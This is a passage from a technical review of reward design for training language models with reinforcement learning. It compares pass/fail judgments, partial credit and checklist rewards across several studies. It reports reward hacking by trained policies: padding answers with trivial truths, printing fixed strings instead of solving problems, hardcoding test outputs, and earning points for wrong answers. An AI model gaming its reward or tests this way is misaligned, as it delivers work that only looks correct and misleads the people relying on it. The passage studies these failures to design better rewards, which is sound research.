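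Yang and colleagues got the best results with a pass/fail reward and no fine-grained score added. They prompted the policy to write two incorrect solutions for each saturated group, to contrast with the correct ones. When they instead took correct solutions and changed only the final answer, the rewards varied just as much, but the averages fell to 27.7 and 33.4. Such a group penalises sound reasoning because the final number was altered. Ties remove a learning signal, but breaking them helps only if the new differences are informative.

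### Ratings against true/false verdicts

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues from the first section is the most direct comparison of coarse and fine scores. They trained two small policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own criteria, and a judge gave the response either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 on each one. The reward was the weighted sum of these judgments. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies. Each cell in the table gives the score out of 100 after training on true/false verdicts, then the score after training on ratings.

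| Judge in training | Policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |

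Ratings did better than true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, mostly those with the stronger judge, but the margins are small. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the average gain was 1.1 points. In 11 of the 16, the two results' one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. Of the other five, four favor ratings and one favors true/false verdicts. Ratings also did better in three of four tests with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, but those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

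Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain in the judge's accuracy that would explain the result. Giving ratings instead of true/false verdicts made the larger judge less accurate, but it made the smaller one more accurate in three of four settings. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers marked a true/false verdict as right or wrong but counted a rating one point away from the reference as 90% agreement. They measured repeatability in a similar way, which may be why ratings seemed more stable in seven of eight settings.

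Using ratings instead of true/false verdicts reduced the share of tied pairs within a group in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. But fewer ties can't be the whole explanation. Only 2.6% to 8.4% of groups were uniform with true/false verdicts, so there were few groups where ratings could add score differences that were missing.

Another of their experiments casts further doubt on the explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts without writing a critique first, the share of uniform groups in the medical training of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, and the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%. The trained policy scored 26.2 on HealthBench and 32.3 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 when the judge wrote critiques, so losing another third of the groups apparently did no harm. The tie counts come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting,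 so they may not represent the other runs.

The study also provides little evidence about a single pass/fail verdict on a whole response. Both forms of its reward were fairly fine-grained, since even a weighted sum of ten true/false verdicts can take many values. A single verdict would have produced far more ties.

### Fine scales that are coarse in use

A wide scale doesn't help if the judge gives almost every response the same score. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write plans that a second, frozen model turned into programs. Half the reward depended on whether the program passed its tests. The other half was the plan's quality score multiplied by how much the plan changed the second model's success rate.

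In one version, a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the plans from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, which allowed 101 possible values, but it gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged plans (95.5%). If quality were normally distributed, this would be like setting a pass mark 1.7 standard deviations below the average, which keeps only about a fifth of the information. At that rate, eight independent plans would all get full marks 69% of the time. If a judge like this supplied the whole reward, a single 9.9 among seven 10s would get GRPO's largest possible negative advantage, −2.65. The scale would then have both the frequent ties of pass/fail rewards and the enlarged small gaps of fine-grained scores.

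With this judge, the system solved 51.5% of programming problems, compared with 54.9% when a specially trained reward model scored the plans and 52.3% when the reward came from the tests alone. Han and colleagues attribute the poor result to saturation. The prompted judge may also have ranked the plans badly when it gave them different scores, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

They had trained the reward model on groups of reasoning texts for the same problem, where one text was sound and the others had a small planted error. On new mathematics problems, it gave sound texts an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27, and it ranked the sound text higher in 99% of pairs. Training on close comparisons gave it a useful spread of scores, which the other judge had not achieved with a finer scale in its prompt.

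### Changes that verdicts hide

Coarse scores also make training harder to monitor. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, asks what someone who sees only a judge's verdicts can learn about a policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge forms a score for each criterion and passes a response if the score is above 7. One policy's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The pass mark is half a standard deviation above the average in both cases, so both policies pass 31% of the time.

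The second set of scores is the first one squeezed towards the pass mark. Every score moves to half its former distance from 7, and none crosses it. Cole calls such a change a *stretch*, whether scores move towards the cutoff or away from it. If s is the old score, τ the pass mark and d any positive number, the new score is

τ + d·(s − τ).

Stretching the scores on each criterion separately changes no verdicts. Every combination of verdicts stays exactly as common as before, so even looking at several criteria together doesn't reveal the stretch. Cole proves that if the scores are normally distributed before and after a change, only this kind of change leaves all these frequencies the same.

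Adding a third grade makes the stretch detectable. With a second cutoff at 5, the first policy gets the lowest grade for 31% of its responses and the second for 7%. Only a stretch of d = 1 keeps the distances to both cutoffs the same. Every criterion needs a second cutoff, because a stretch in the scores for a pass/fail criterion can still go undetected. Under the same assumption, a fourth or fifth grade reveals no further stretches.

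Cole tested this with grades from a Qwen3.5-27B judge, which marked answers to mathematics and science problems as failing, partly meeting or fully meeting each of seven criteria. About 17% of the grades were "partly meeting". Cole fitted a normal model to the grades and stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. All 14 stretches changed the distribution of the three grades without changing the pass/fail results. A test on 1,024 responses detected the change at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This is a best case because both distributions were known in advance.

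Some changes in a policy cannot be detected from a judge's scores, however fine the scale. If better answers raise all seven scores in fixed proportions, a confident style that raises them in the same proportions is indistinguishable from better work by score alone. Cole constructed two such policies on the mathematics data. Their grades had the same distribution across all 2,187 possible combinations, but their predicted accuracies differed by 18 percentage points. Continuous scores from this judge would not have revealed the difference either. A developer needs evidence from outside the judge, such as known answers or a second judge with different errors.

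Cole built these examples deliberately, and four searches of responses from real training runs found no exactly hidden change. The normal model fitted the mathematics and science data only roughly and failed on medical questions. Cole recommends rewarding all three grades, but the argument about monitoring requires only that developers record them, and they could do that while still training on pass or fail.

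### HERO: fine-grained scores within passes and fails

Tao and colleagues looked for a way to keep the real differences that a pass mark removes without letting a reward model overrule the verdict. Their method, HERO, first uses a program to sort the responses to a mathematics problem into passes and fails. A reward model then scores each response, and HERO rescales the scores r separately within the two sets:

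reward of a fail = −α + 2α · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

reward of a pass = 1 − β + 2β · (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest scores in the set. With α and β both at 0.1, fails earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.1. An impressive wrong answer can earn more than other wrong answers, but never more than a response that passes.

The researchers trained two models on 2,000 problems at a time. They compared HERO with rewards from each of its two parts alone, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM and the checking program. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Each cell gives the average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers, then the average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, where GPT-4o judged the model's answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%.

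| Training problems | Reward model alone | Program alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row and in all six comparisons using the second model, OctoThinker-8B. Training with the program alone worked worst when the training answers were hard to check, and left the model scoring slightly below its starting point on the easily checked tests.

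Fine-grained scores mattered more among fails than among passes. Using them only for fails raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on tests with easily checked answers and from 62.2% to 68.4% on tests with hard-to-check ones. This is probably because the checking program fails many good responses, which a reward model can rank above the bad ones. Of three such programs that Tao and colleagues tested on hard-to-check answers, even the best failed 32% of the correct ones. The passes contain almost no wrong answers, so there is less to correct.

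GRPO's normalisation gives the reward model more influence when all the responses in a group pass or all fail. With α and β again at 0.1, in a group of four passes and four fails with evenly spaced scores, the best pass gets an advantage of 1.19 and the worst pass 0.79, a difference of 0.40. If all eight responses pass, the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53, a difference nearly eight times as large. Here β cancels out, and so does the size of the gaps in the reward model's scores. HERO therefore recovers a learning signal from uniform groups, but it also enlarges small score differences again, which pass/fail rewards had prevented.

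HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Standard GRPO should cancel this weight, because the whole group shares it and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. But Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on hard-to-check answers. Either their training left out this division, or accuracy varies by several points between runs by chance, in which case some of HERO's smaller leads may also be due to chance.

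The best width for the two ranges depended on how reliable the checker was. When it could check the answers reliably, the narrowest range tested, 0.05, worked best. On mixed problems, where the checker marked many correct answers wrong, wider ranges of 0.1 or 0.2 did better. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

HERO depends on a first pass/fail check that almost never passes a wrong answer. The three checking programs passed at most 1.6% of wrong answers, while AceMath-7B-RM with a cutoff of 3 passed 33.5%. If a judge like that sorted the responses, a wrong answer it passed would receive a reward of at least 0.9, and a correct answer it failed would receive at most 0.1. The finer scores within each group could not reverse that order.

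## All-or-nothing reward versus partial credit in factuality, search and code

A judge can check many responses in parts, such as the claims in a biography or the tests for a program. Training can use *partial credit*, which rewards each correct part, or an *all-or-nothing reward*, which gives 1 if every part is correct and 0 otherwise. Partial credit scores a nearly correct response above a nonsensical one, so fewer groups have responses that all get the same reward. But it also rewards any part that the policy can get right without doing the task.

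### Factual claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two Qwen3 models to make fewer factual errors. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a search program picked eight passages from these pages for each response, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole response against them. The reward, called *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR), was 1 if this judge found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. Responses weren't penalized for leaving out information or for making claims that the passages didn't mention.

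The alternative reward, VeriScore, gives partial credit. Qwen3-32B splits the response into individual claims and checks each one against four passages. The reward is the share of claims that the passages support. In a third set of runs, a general judge rated the overall quality of each response from 0 to 10.

The table shows the share of false claims in long answers, the share of wrong answers to short questions, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. All figures are percentages.

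| Model and training reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| General judge, 0–10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| General judge, 0–10 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
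| Binary RAR | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

The general judge's ratings depended little on factual accuracy. In one example, correcting a response's factual error raised its rating by only 0.1. Training on these ratings made long answers less accurate.

On Qwen3-8B, training with either VeriScore or Binary RAR removed over a third of the false claims. Binary RAR's three-point lead in accuracy may come from longer training, because Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, when general benchmarks were getting worse, and ran the others for about 2,000. The rewards differed more in quality, as the model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval with VeriScore, despite about half as many steps, and 0.8 with Binary RAR. On Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a larger lead in accuracy and a smaller one in quality.

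The test for long answers counted supported claims much as VeriScore does, so it didn't favor the all-or-nothing reward. Binary RAR reduced Qwen3-8B's claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6 per response, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The results on short questions depend heavily on how the reward treats "I don't know". This reply contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B gave this reply to 55% of questions in PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and 28% of those in GPQA, a graduate science test. It mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, the model was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

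### Which change protected quality?

Unlike VeriScore, binary RAR takes only two values, judges the response as a whole, and penalises contradictions instead of missing support. Chen and colleagues tried three rewards that fall between the two.

| Reward | Two values | Whole response | Only contradictions count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | no | no | no | Quality fell |
| VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5 | yes | no | no | Quality fell |
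| Share of claims not contradicted | no | no | yes | Quality fell; true but less relevant statements |
| 0–10 rating by Binary RAR's judge | no | yes | yes | Policy exploited the judge's taste in style |
| Binary RAR | yes | yes | yes | Quality held |

Two values were not enough by themselves, since adding a pass mark to VeriScore didn't prevent the damage. Counting only contradictions wasn't enough either.

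The 0–10 rating is the study's best evidence for pass/fail rewards. It is also the closest comparison to Binary RAR, because it used the same judge and passages and nearly all of the same instructions. The judge rated its confidence that a response had no errors, with 8 to 10 meaning "very confident". Two error-free responses that would get the same reward under Binary RAR could therefore get an 8 and a 10, and GRPO would reinforce whatever made the judge more confident.

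No experiment isolates the effect of judging the response as a whole. One could have done so by having the judge check each claim separately and giving a reward of 1 only if it found none contradicted. The pass mark of 0.5 also changed how strict the reward was, because a response can pass with almost half its claims unsupported. A VeriScore reward that passed only fully supported responses might have worked better, or might have passed too few responses for the model to learn from.

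To see why strictness matters, suppose a response makes ten claims. The passages support six, contradict one and don't mention the other three. The table shows the response's reward before and after three changes.

| Response | VeriScore | VeriScore, pass mark 0.5 | Share not contradicted | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ten obvious truths added | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
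| Contradicted claim removed | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replaced by one obvious truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Padding a response with true statements raises its VeriScore more than correcting the error does. Padding does not raise the reward under Binary RAR, because true statements cannot make up for a false one. Chen and colleagues found that policies trained on VeriScore padded their responses with irrelevant facts and drifted towards vague, trivially true statements. Such statements are also the easiest to find support for, while a correct but obscure detail gets no credit if the passages omit it.

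The last row shows a weakness of all four rewards. Under Binary RAR, an extra claim can't raise the reward and may lower it. If each claim has a 5% chance of contradicting the passages, a response with one claim passes 95% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with thirty 21%. If a policy can't distinguish its wrong claims from its correct ones, it can pass more often only by making fewer claims.

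With a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the policy learned to write brief, uninformative responses, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run also used 0.001 and kept its quality, while the Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so the safe value probably depends on the model. Chen and colleagues also had a rule to stop a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The two-valued reward removed the incentive to pad, but keeping the answers informative depended on the KL penalty and the stopping rule.

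### A search agent that earned points for wrong answers

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes another kind of partial credit, given for good working habits. The book is an engineer's record of failed training runs, one of which trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents.

The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The main one was F1, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "Emily Brontë", the wrong answer "Charlotte Brontë" still has an F1 of 0.5. A second term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved documents. The other three subtracted points for making many searches, repeating queries and writing malformed commands.

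At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent looked careful and economical because it scored 88% on the grounding measure and made about one search per question. Around step 1,302, its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Doubling the limit only delayed the collapse to step 1,416.

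Verma blames the additive form of the reward, because each term counted whether or not the answer was right. If all the answers in a group are equally wrong, the other four terms alone determine which ones training reinforces. Changing the weights would change which habits are rewarded most, but wrong answers would still receive points.

Verma's solution was a *gate* that multiplies the points for behavior by a function of F1:

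reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − search cost − repetition − malformed commands),

where each term in the brackets includes its weight and σ is the sigmoid. An answer that shares no words with the reference gets 0 however tidy the search was. The multiplier is 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. "Charlotte Brontë" would therefore still earn half the main reward and some of the rest, since the gate is only as good as the measure that controls it.

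According to Verma, once the gate was in place, the agent stopped gaining reward in ways that reduced accuracy. In a later comparison, a run without the gate didn't collapse but did worse than the gated version. A run on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600, after the agent had begun to call the search tool repeatedly. So the points for behavior were useful as long as the agent couldn't get them for wrong answers.

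The size of the fall in accuracy, from 26.8% to 19.9%, is uncertain. Verma reports that two evaluations of one later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the fall, and its cause is unresolved. The collapse that followed the fall is better evidence that something was wrong with the reward.

Verma had turned to partial credit because of an early run with pass/fail rewards in which the model failed an exact check on every response for 156 steps and learned nothing. Groups in which every response passes or every response fails can also become common late in training, so the book recommends counting the two kinds separately to see whether the prompts are too easy or too hard.

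A model can still learn when many of its groups are uniform. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition mathematics had zero reward and zero loss on 70% of its training steps. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%.

The gate can bring the same problem back. If F1 is zero on almost every response, almost every reward is zero too, and the points for behavior can't help the agent start learning. Verma recommends using easier questions or training on example answers first.

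### Programs and their tests

A model can avoid contradicting any facts by giving a response with no content, but it can't satisfy an all-or-nothing reward for code by doing less, because an empty program normally fails its tests.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open coding model, with a reward of 1 if a program passed every sampled test and 0 otherwise. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, they avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that they used the 15 hardest tests for problems that had many. Training on about 24,000 problems raised the model's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 53.0% to 60.6%.

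To illustrate their worry about partial credit, suppose a problem has 16 tests, and the correct output is "yes" on eight and "no" on the other eight. A program that always prints "no" earns 0.5 if the reward is the share of tests passed, but nothing if the reward requires passing all 16.

Partial credit for slow programs is a less obvious problem. Many competition problems can be solved by trying every possibility, but only for small inputs. If 12 of 15 tests have small inputs, this approach earns 0.8. An attempt at the efficient algorithm with one bug may fail every test and earn 0, even though it is closer to a full solution. Training then moves the policy towards the slow method. With an all-or-nothing reward, both programs get 0, so the policy learns nothing from either but isn't pushed towards the slow method.

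In *Magistral* (2025), the French AI company Mistral compared all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for code on a 24-billion-parameter model over 250 training steps. When the reward was the share of tests passed, training discarded only a third as much data, because fewer groups of responses had identical rewards. But the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its responses grew longer more slowly during training. Mistral suggests that partial credit may give a false signal to incorrect solutions and make the reward more sensitive to small inconsistencies between programs.

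This is a small difference from a single comparison, in which both runs had the same number of steps. Each step with the all-or-nothing reward takes more compute because the model has to write more responses to replace the discarded ones. With the same compute, the partial-credit run could have trained for more steps and might have caught up.

There is also little sign that partial credit makes deliberate cheating on tests more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that reward hacking took hold slightly later when the reward was the share of tests passed than when it required passing every test, but the difference was not significant. Reward hacking eventually reached about the same level under both rewards.

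*X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained on the share of tests passed. Its developers read 700 of the model's programs for LiveCodeBench and found cheating patterns in 60, most of which had the problem's sample inputs and outputs written into the code. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, so the cheating did not inflate the benchmark score, though it accounted for 59 of the model's 134 failures. There was no matching run on the all-tests reward, so we can't say whether partial credit caused the cheating.

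### Wrong tests and uneven tests

All-or-nothing rewards need nearly perfect tests. X-Coder estimates that 5.27% of its tests have a wrong expected output. If such errors are independent, 56% of problems with 15 tests contain at least one, and on those problems a correct program always gets 0. If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, a correct program loses only about a twentieth of its reward on average. Some of this loss also cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean, because all the programs in a group face the same tests. Luo and colleagues removed every task whose official solution failed a test before training. According to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the team also filtered problems by difficulty, which should reduce the number of groups in which every program gets the same reward.

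*RefineRL* (2026) uses a compromise between all-or-nothing reward and proportional credit. It runs the tests in order, counts how many a program passes before its first failure, divides by the total number of tests and squares the result. With 15 tests, passing the first adds 0.004 and passing the last adds 0.13, whereas each would add 0.067 without squaring. The slow program that passes the first 12 tests now receives 0.64 instead of 0.8.

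Squaring the scores makes a complete solution stand out more from the rest of its group, but it doesn't change the ranking. In a group without a complete solution, the slow program still scores higher than the promising one with a bug. If the group has only two different scores, squaring has no effect after GRPO's normalisation.

Partial credit has a different fault when the model repairs existing software. Suppose 95 of a project's 100 tests pass before the model touches it. A change that does nothing scores 0.95. Fixing one fault may add 0.01, while breaking a widely used function may subtract 0.40. *CodeLift* (2026) measured this imbalance on real repair tasks. When the reward was the share of tests passed, a change that broke more than it fixed moved the reward 3.71 times as far, on average, as one that fixed more than it broke, so the model would mostly learn caution. CodeLift instead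 rewards progress from the project's original state, which lowered the ratio to 1.08.

### When partial credit is sound

Partial credit is sound if a policy can't earn any part of it without making progress on the task. One way to check is to work out how much credit a response that ignores the prompt could earn.

*Agnostics* (2025) reports a reward that failed this check. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua. A program that passed all its tests earned 1, and one that ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2. They intended the partial credit to help a model that was still learning the language. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. The model began to introduce its answer as a "draft" and then write a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". After training, it solved fewer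 Lua problems than a model the team had trained on Fortran.

The bonus was only a fifth of the full reward. But if seven programs in a group crash and one prints "0", GRPO's normalisation gives the one that ran the same advantage that a complete solution would get among seven failures. Making the bonus smaller would therefore hardly have helped on problems that the model couldn't yet solve.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) goes further in the same direction. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The share of tests passed determines only the remaining 0.4. The author chose these stages because many of the model's programs crashed or produced no output, and the stages give such a model something to learn from. Once every program in a group prints something, the 0.6 cancels out and only the tests count. Until then, a one-line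 program that prints "0" scores 0.6, while a serious attempt that crashes scores 0.2.

Verma makes a similar distinction for agents that fill in web forms. Rewarding an agent for clicking on a field teaches it to click, whereas rewarding it for a field that a program has confirmed to contain the correct value requires it to do part of the job. Points for efficiency should wait until the agent has made confirmed progress or finished, because otherwise it could earn them by giving up at once. But penalties for unsafe or malformed actions should always apply.

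VeriScore fails the check because obvious truths get full marks. Binary RAR also fails, because "I don't know" gets a reward of 1 whatever the prompt. All-or-nothing rewards need the check as much as partial credit does, because rewarding only complete success doesn't help unless success includes answering the question. For factual answers, that would mean also requiring the response to be useful, and usefulness is harder to verify than a contradiction.

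Even credit that passes the check can reward an approach that never leads to a complete solution. The slow program does solve the small cases, but improving it further won't produce the efficient algorithm. Partial credit is safest where the parts add up to the whole, as with the fields of a form, and least safe where a complete solution requires a different approach. It is also most useful before the policy has produced any complete solutions. Once most groups contain both passes and failures, the all-or-nothing reward provides a training signal by itself, and there is less reason to keep rewarding the parts.

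## How summed yes/no items become a fine-grained score

For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers often train on a checklist reward, which is the weighted share of yes/no items that a response meets. Adding up the items restores much of the detail that a single pass/fail verdict removes, including small score differences that a policy can learn to exploit.

### The formula and its values

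*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which *RAR^2* (2026) also uses to score responses:

reward = Σ wᵢ·sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights),

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the item and 0 otherwise. An item that describes a mistake has a negative weight, and a limit at 0 can keep the total from going below zero.

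*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) divides the summed score by the total weight of the items to make rewards comparable between prompts with different checklists. This makes almost no difference under GRPO, the training method used in the paper, because group normalisation cancels any factor that all responses to a prompt share.

With K items of equal weight, the reward has K + 1 possible values, so ten items give 11. With unequal weights it can have up to 2^K values, or 1,024 for ten items, if no two combinations of items have the same total. Real checklists fall in between. Gunjal and colleagues give a seven-item checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. They weighted essential items 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and items about avoiding common mistakes 0.9. With these weights, the checklist has 34 possible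 rewards, more than three times as many as a rating from 1 to 10 allows.

The extra values make it easy for two nearly identical responses to get different rewards. Suppose a prompt asks how to treat a mild sunburn, and the checklist has ten items of equal weight. Two responses meet the same seven items and both recommend a moisturiser, but the second adds "because it moisturises the skin". The judge accepts this as meeting an eighth item, which requires an explanation of why moisturiser helps. The rewards are 0.7 and 0.8. If the other six responses in the group also score 0.7, GRPO gives the second response the maximum advantage of 2.65. A single verdict with a pass mark of seven items would have given all eight responses the same reward.

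If every item passes half the time and the items vary independently, two responses tie 50% of the time with one item and 18% of the time with ten. Real items tend to pass or fail together, which makes ties more common. In the medical training runs described earlier, about a third of pairs tied.

A sum of yes/no verdicts is still coarser than a sum of continuous scores. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a judge's scores put a whole group of responses in the correct order. With Mistral-7B as the judge, summing its yes/no verdicts ordered 31.4% of groups correctly, compared with 75.3% when summing its log-odds of "yes" over "no". With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 62.8% and 84.9%. The test counts a tie between unequal responses as an error, and Fan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to ties. *Mitigating False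 Credit Propagation* (2026) avoids most ties by using the judge's probability for each medical item instead of its verdict.

### What the policy climbs

An earlier section showed that a policy can raise its pass rate gradually even though each verdict is a step. A checklist has one such pass rate for every item. If pᵢ is the probability that a response from the policy passes item i, and W is the total positive weight, the expected reward (ignoring any limit at 0) is

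E[reward] = Σ wᵢ·pᵢ / W, with gradient Σ (wᵢ/W)·∇pᵢ.

Training therefore focuses mostly on the items where a small change in the policy raises the score most. An item's difficulty doesn't affect how many points it adds. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as many points as a reminder to drink water, which the policy can already write.

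A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each item depends on its own parameter, and a small increase in that parameter raises the item's pass rate p in proportion to p(1 − p). A critical item has a weight of 3 and passes 1% of the time, and an easy item has a weight of 1 and passes 50% of the time. The gradient of the expected score is then proportional to 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.03, for the critical item and 0.25 for the easy one, which is about eight times as large. The critical item has the larger gradient only after the easy item's pass rate exceeds about 97%.

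A policy that can learn to satisfy the critical item will still do so eventually, because satisfying it always raises the sum. The danger is greatest when the policy can't learn it or the run ends first, since points from easy items can then make up for the points lost on the critical one. The table shows two answers to "My father has had chest pain for an hour. What should we do?"

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
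|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the family to call an ambulance now | 3 | yes | no |
| Tells him to stop and rest | 1 | yes | yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | 1 | yes | yes |
| Asks which medicines he takes | 1 | yes | yes |
| Lists common causes of chest pain | 1 | no | yes |
| Recommends a healthy diet | 1 | no | yes |
| Suggests keeping a symptom diary | 1 | no | yes |
| Expresses sympathy | 1 | no | no |
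| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only response A contains the advice that matters, which is about the ambulance, but B gets the same score by meeting three easy items. If B also included a sympathetic sentence, it would score higher than A. To guarantee that any response with the ambulance item beats any response without it, that item would need a weight above 7, the combined weight of all the others. This can't work for two critical items, because each would have to outweigh a total that includes the other.

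The acidosis checklist has the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their checklists to label an item essential if a response would be invalid without it. One essential item, weighted 1.0, is a clear recommendation of the safe dose. A response that omits the dose can get the same reward by explaining why doctors correct the acidosis only partly at first (0.7) and mentioning that it is severe (0.3). *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a plain sum assumes items contribute independently, although some are prerequisites for others. In this checklist, for example, a detailed calculation is worth little if the formula is wrong.

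*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured these incentives before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the checklist reward by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase with the same meaning changed it. An answer could therefore lose its most important sentence, gain a technical term and come out ahead. (The next section describes what happens when a policy trains on such rewards.)

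An item's influence also depends on how well the judge can check it. Fan and colleagues define an item's *reward gain* as its average score among responses that meet it minus its average score among those that don't. For yes/no verdicts, this is the share of responses meeting the item that the judge passes, minus the share of those not meeting it that the judge passes. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The effective weight is the nominal weight times the gain. An item with a weight of 3 and a gain of 0.3 counts for 0.9, less than an item with a weight of 1 that the judge always checks correctly. If the critical items are harder to check, this further reduces their influence on the sum.

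Equalising the gains doesn't solve this. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the items, the share of groups ranked correctly fell from 31.4% to 30.7% for the yes/no sum and from 75.3% to 70.3% for log-odds. Dividing by a small gain also enlarges the judge's errors on that item.

### How summing sharpens a shared bias

Adding up items strengthens the training signal for anything that affects all of them. In the earlier model, a stylistic trick raised the pass rate of a single verdict from 50% to 57.9%, which gave it a normalised advantage of 0.16.

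Now suppose the checklist has sixteen equally weighted items, the trick raises each item's pass rate by the same amount, and the items otherwise vary independently. The average reward again rises by 0.079, but the standard deviation falls from 0.5 for one verdict to 0.5/√16, or 0.125, for the mean of sixteen. The normalised advantage is therefore 0.63, four times as large as with one verdict. Counting a tie as half a win, a response with the trick beats one without it 54% of the time under a single verdict and 67% under the checklist.

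Yes/no scoring still removes about a fifth of the incentive, as it did for a single verdict. A mean of sixteen continuous scores would give the trick an advantage of 0.80. But combining sixteen items quadruples the advantage under both yes/no and continuous scoring, which far outweighs the reduction. Even two independent yes/no items give the trick an advantage of 0.22, more than the 0.20 it had under one continuous score.

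Real items aren't independent. A good response tends to pass most of them, and a judge's overall impression can affect every verdict, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. If every pair of items has a correlation of ρ, the trick's normalised advantage with K items is

0.16 · √( K / (1 + (K − 1)·ρ) ).

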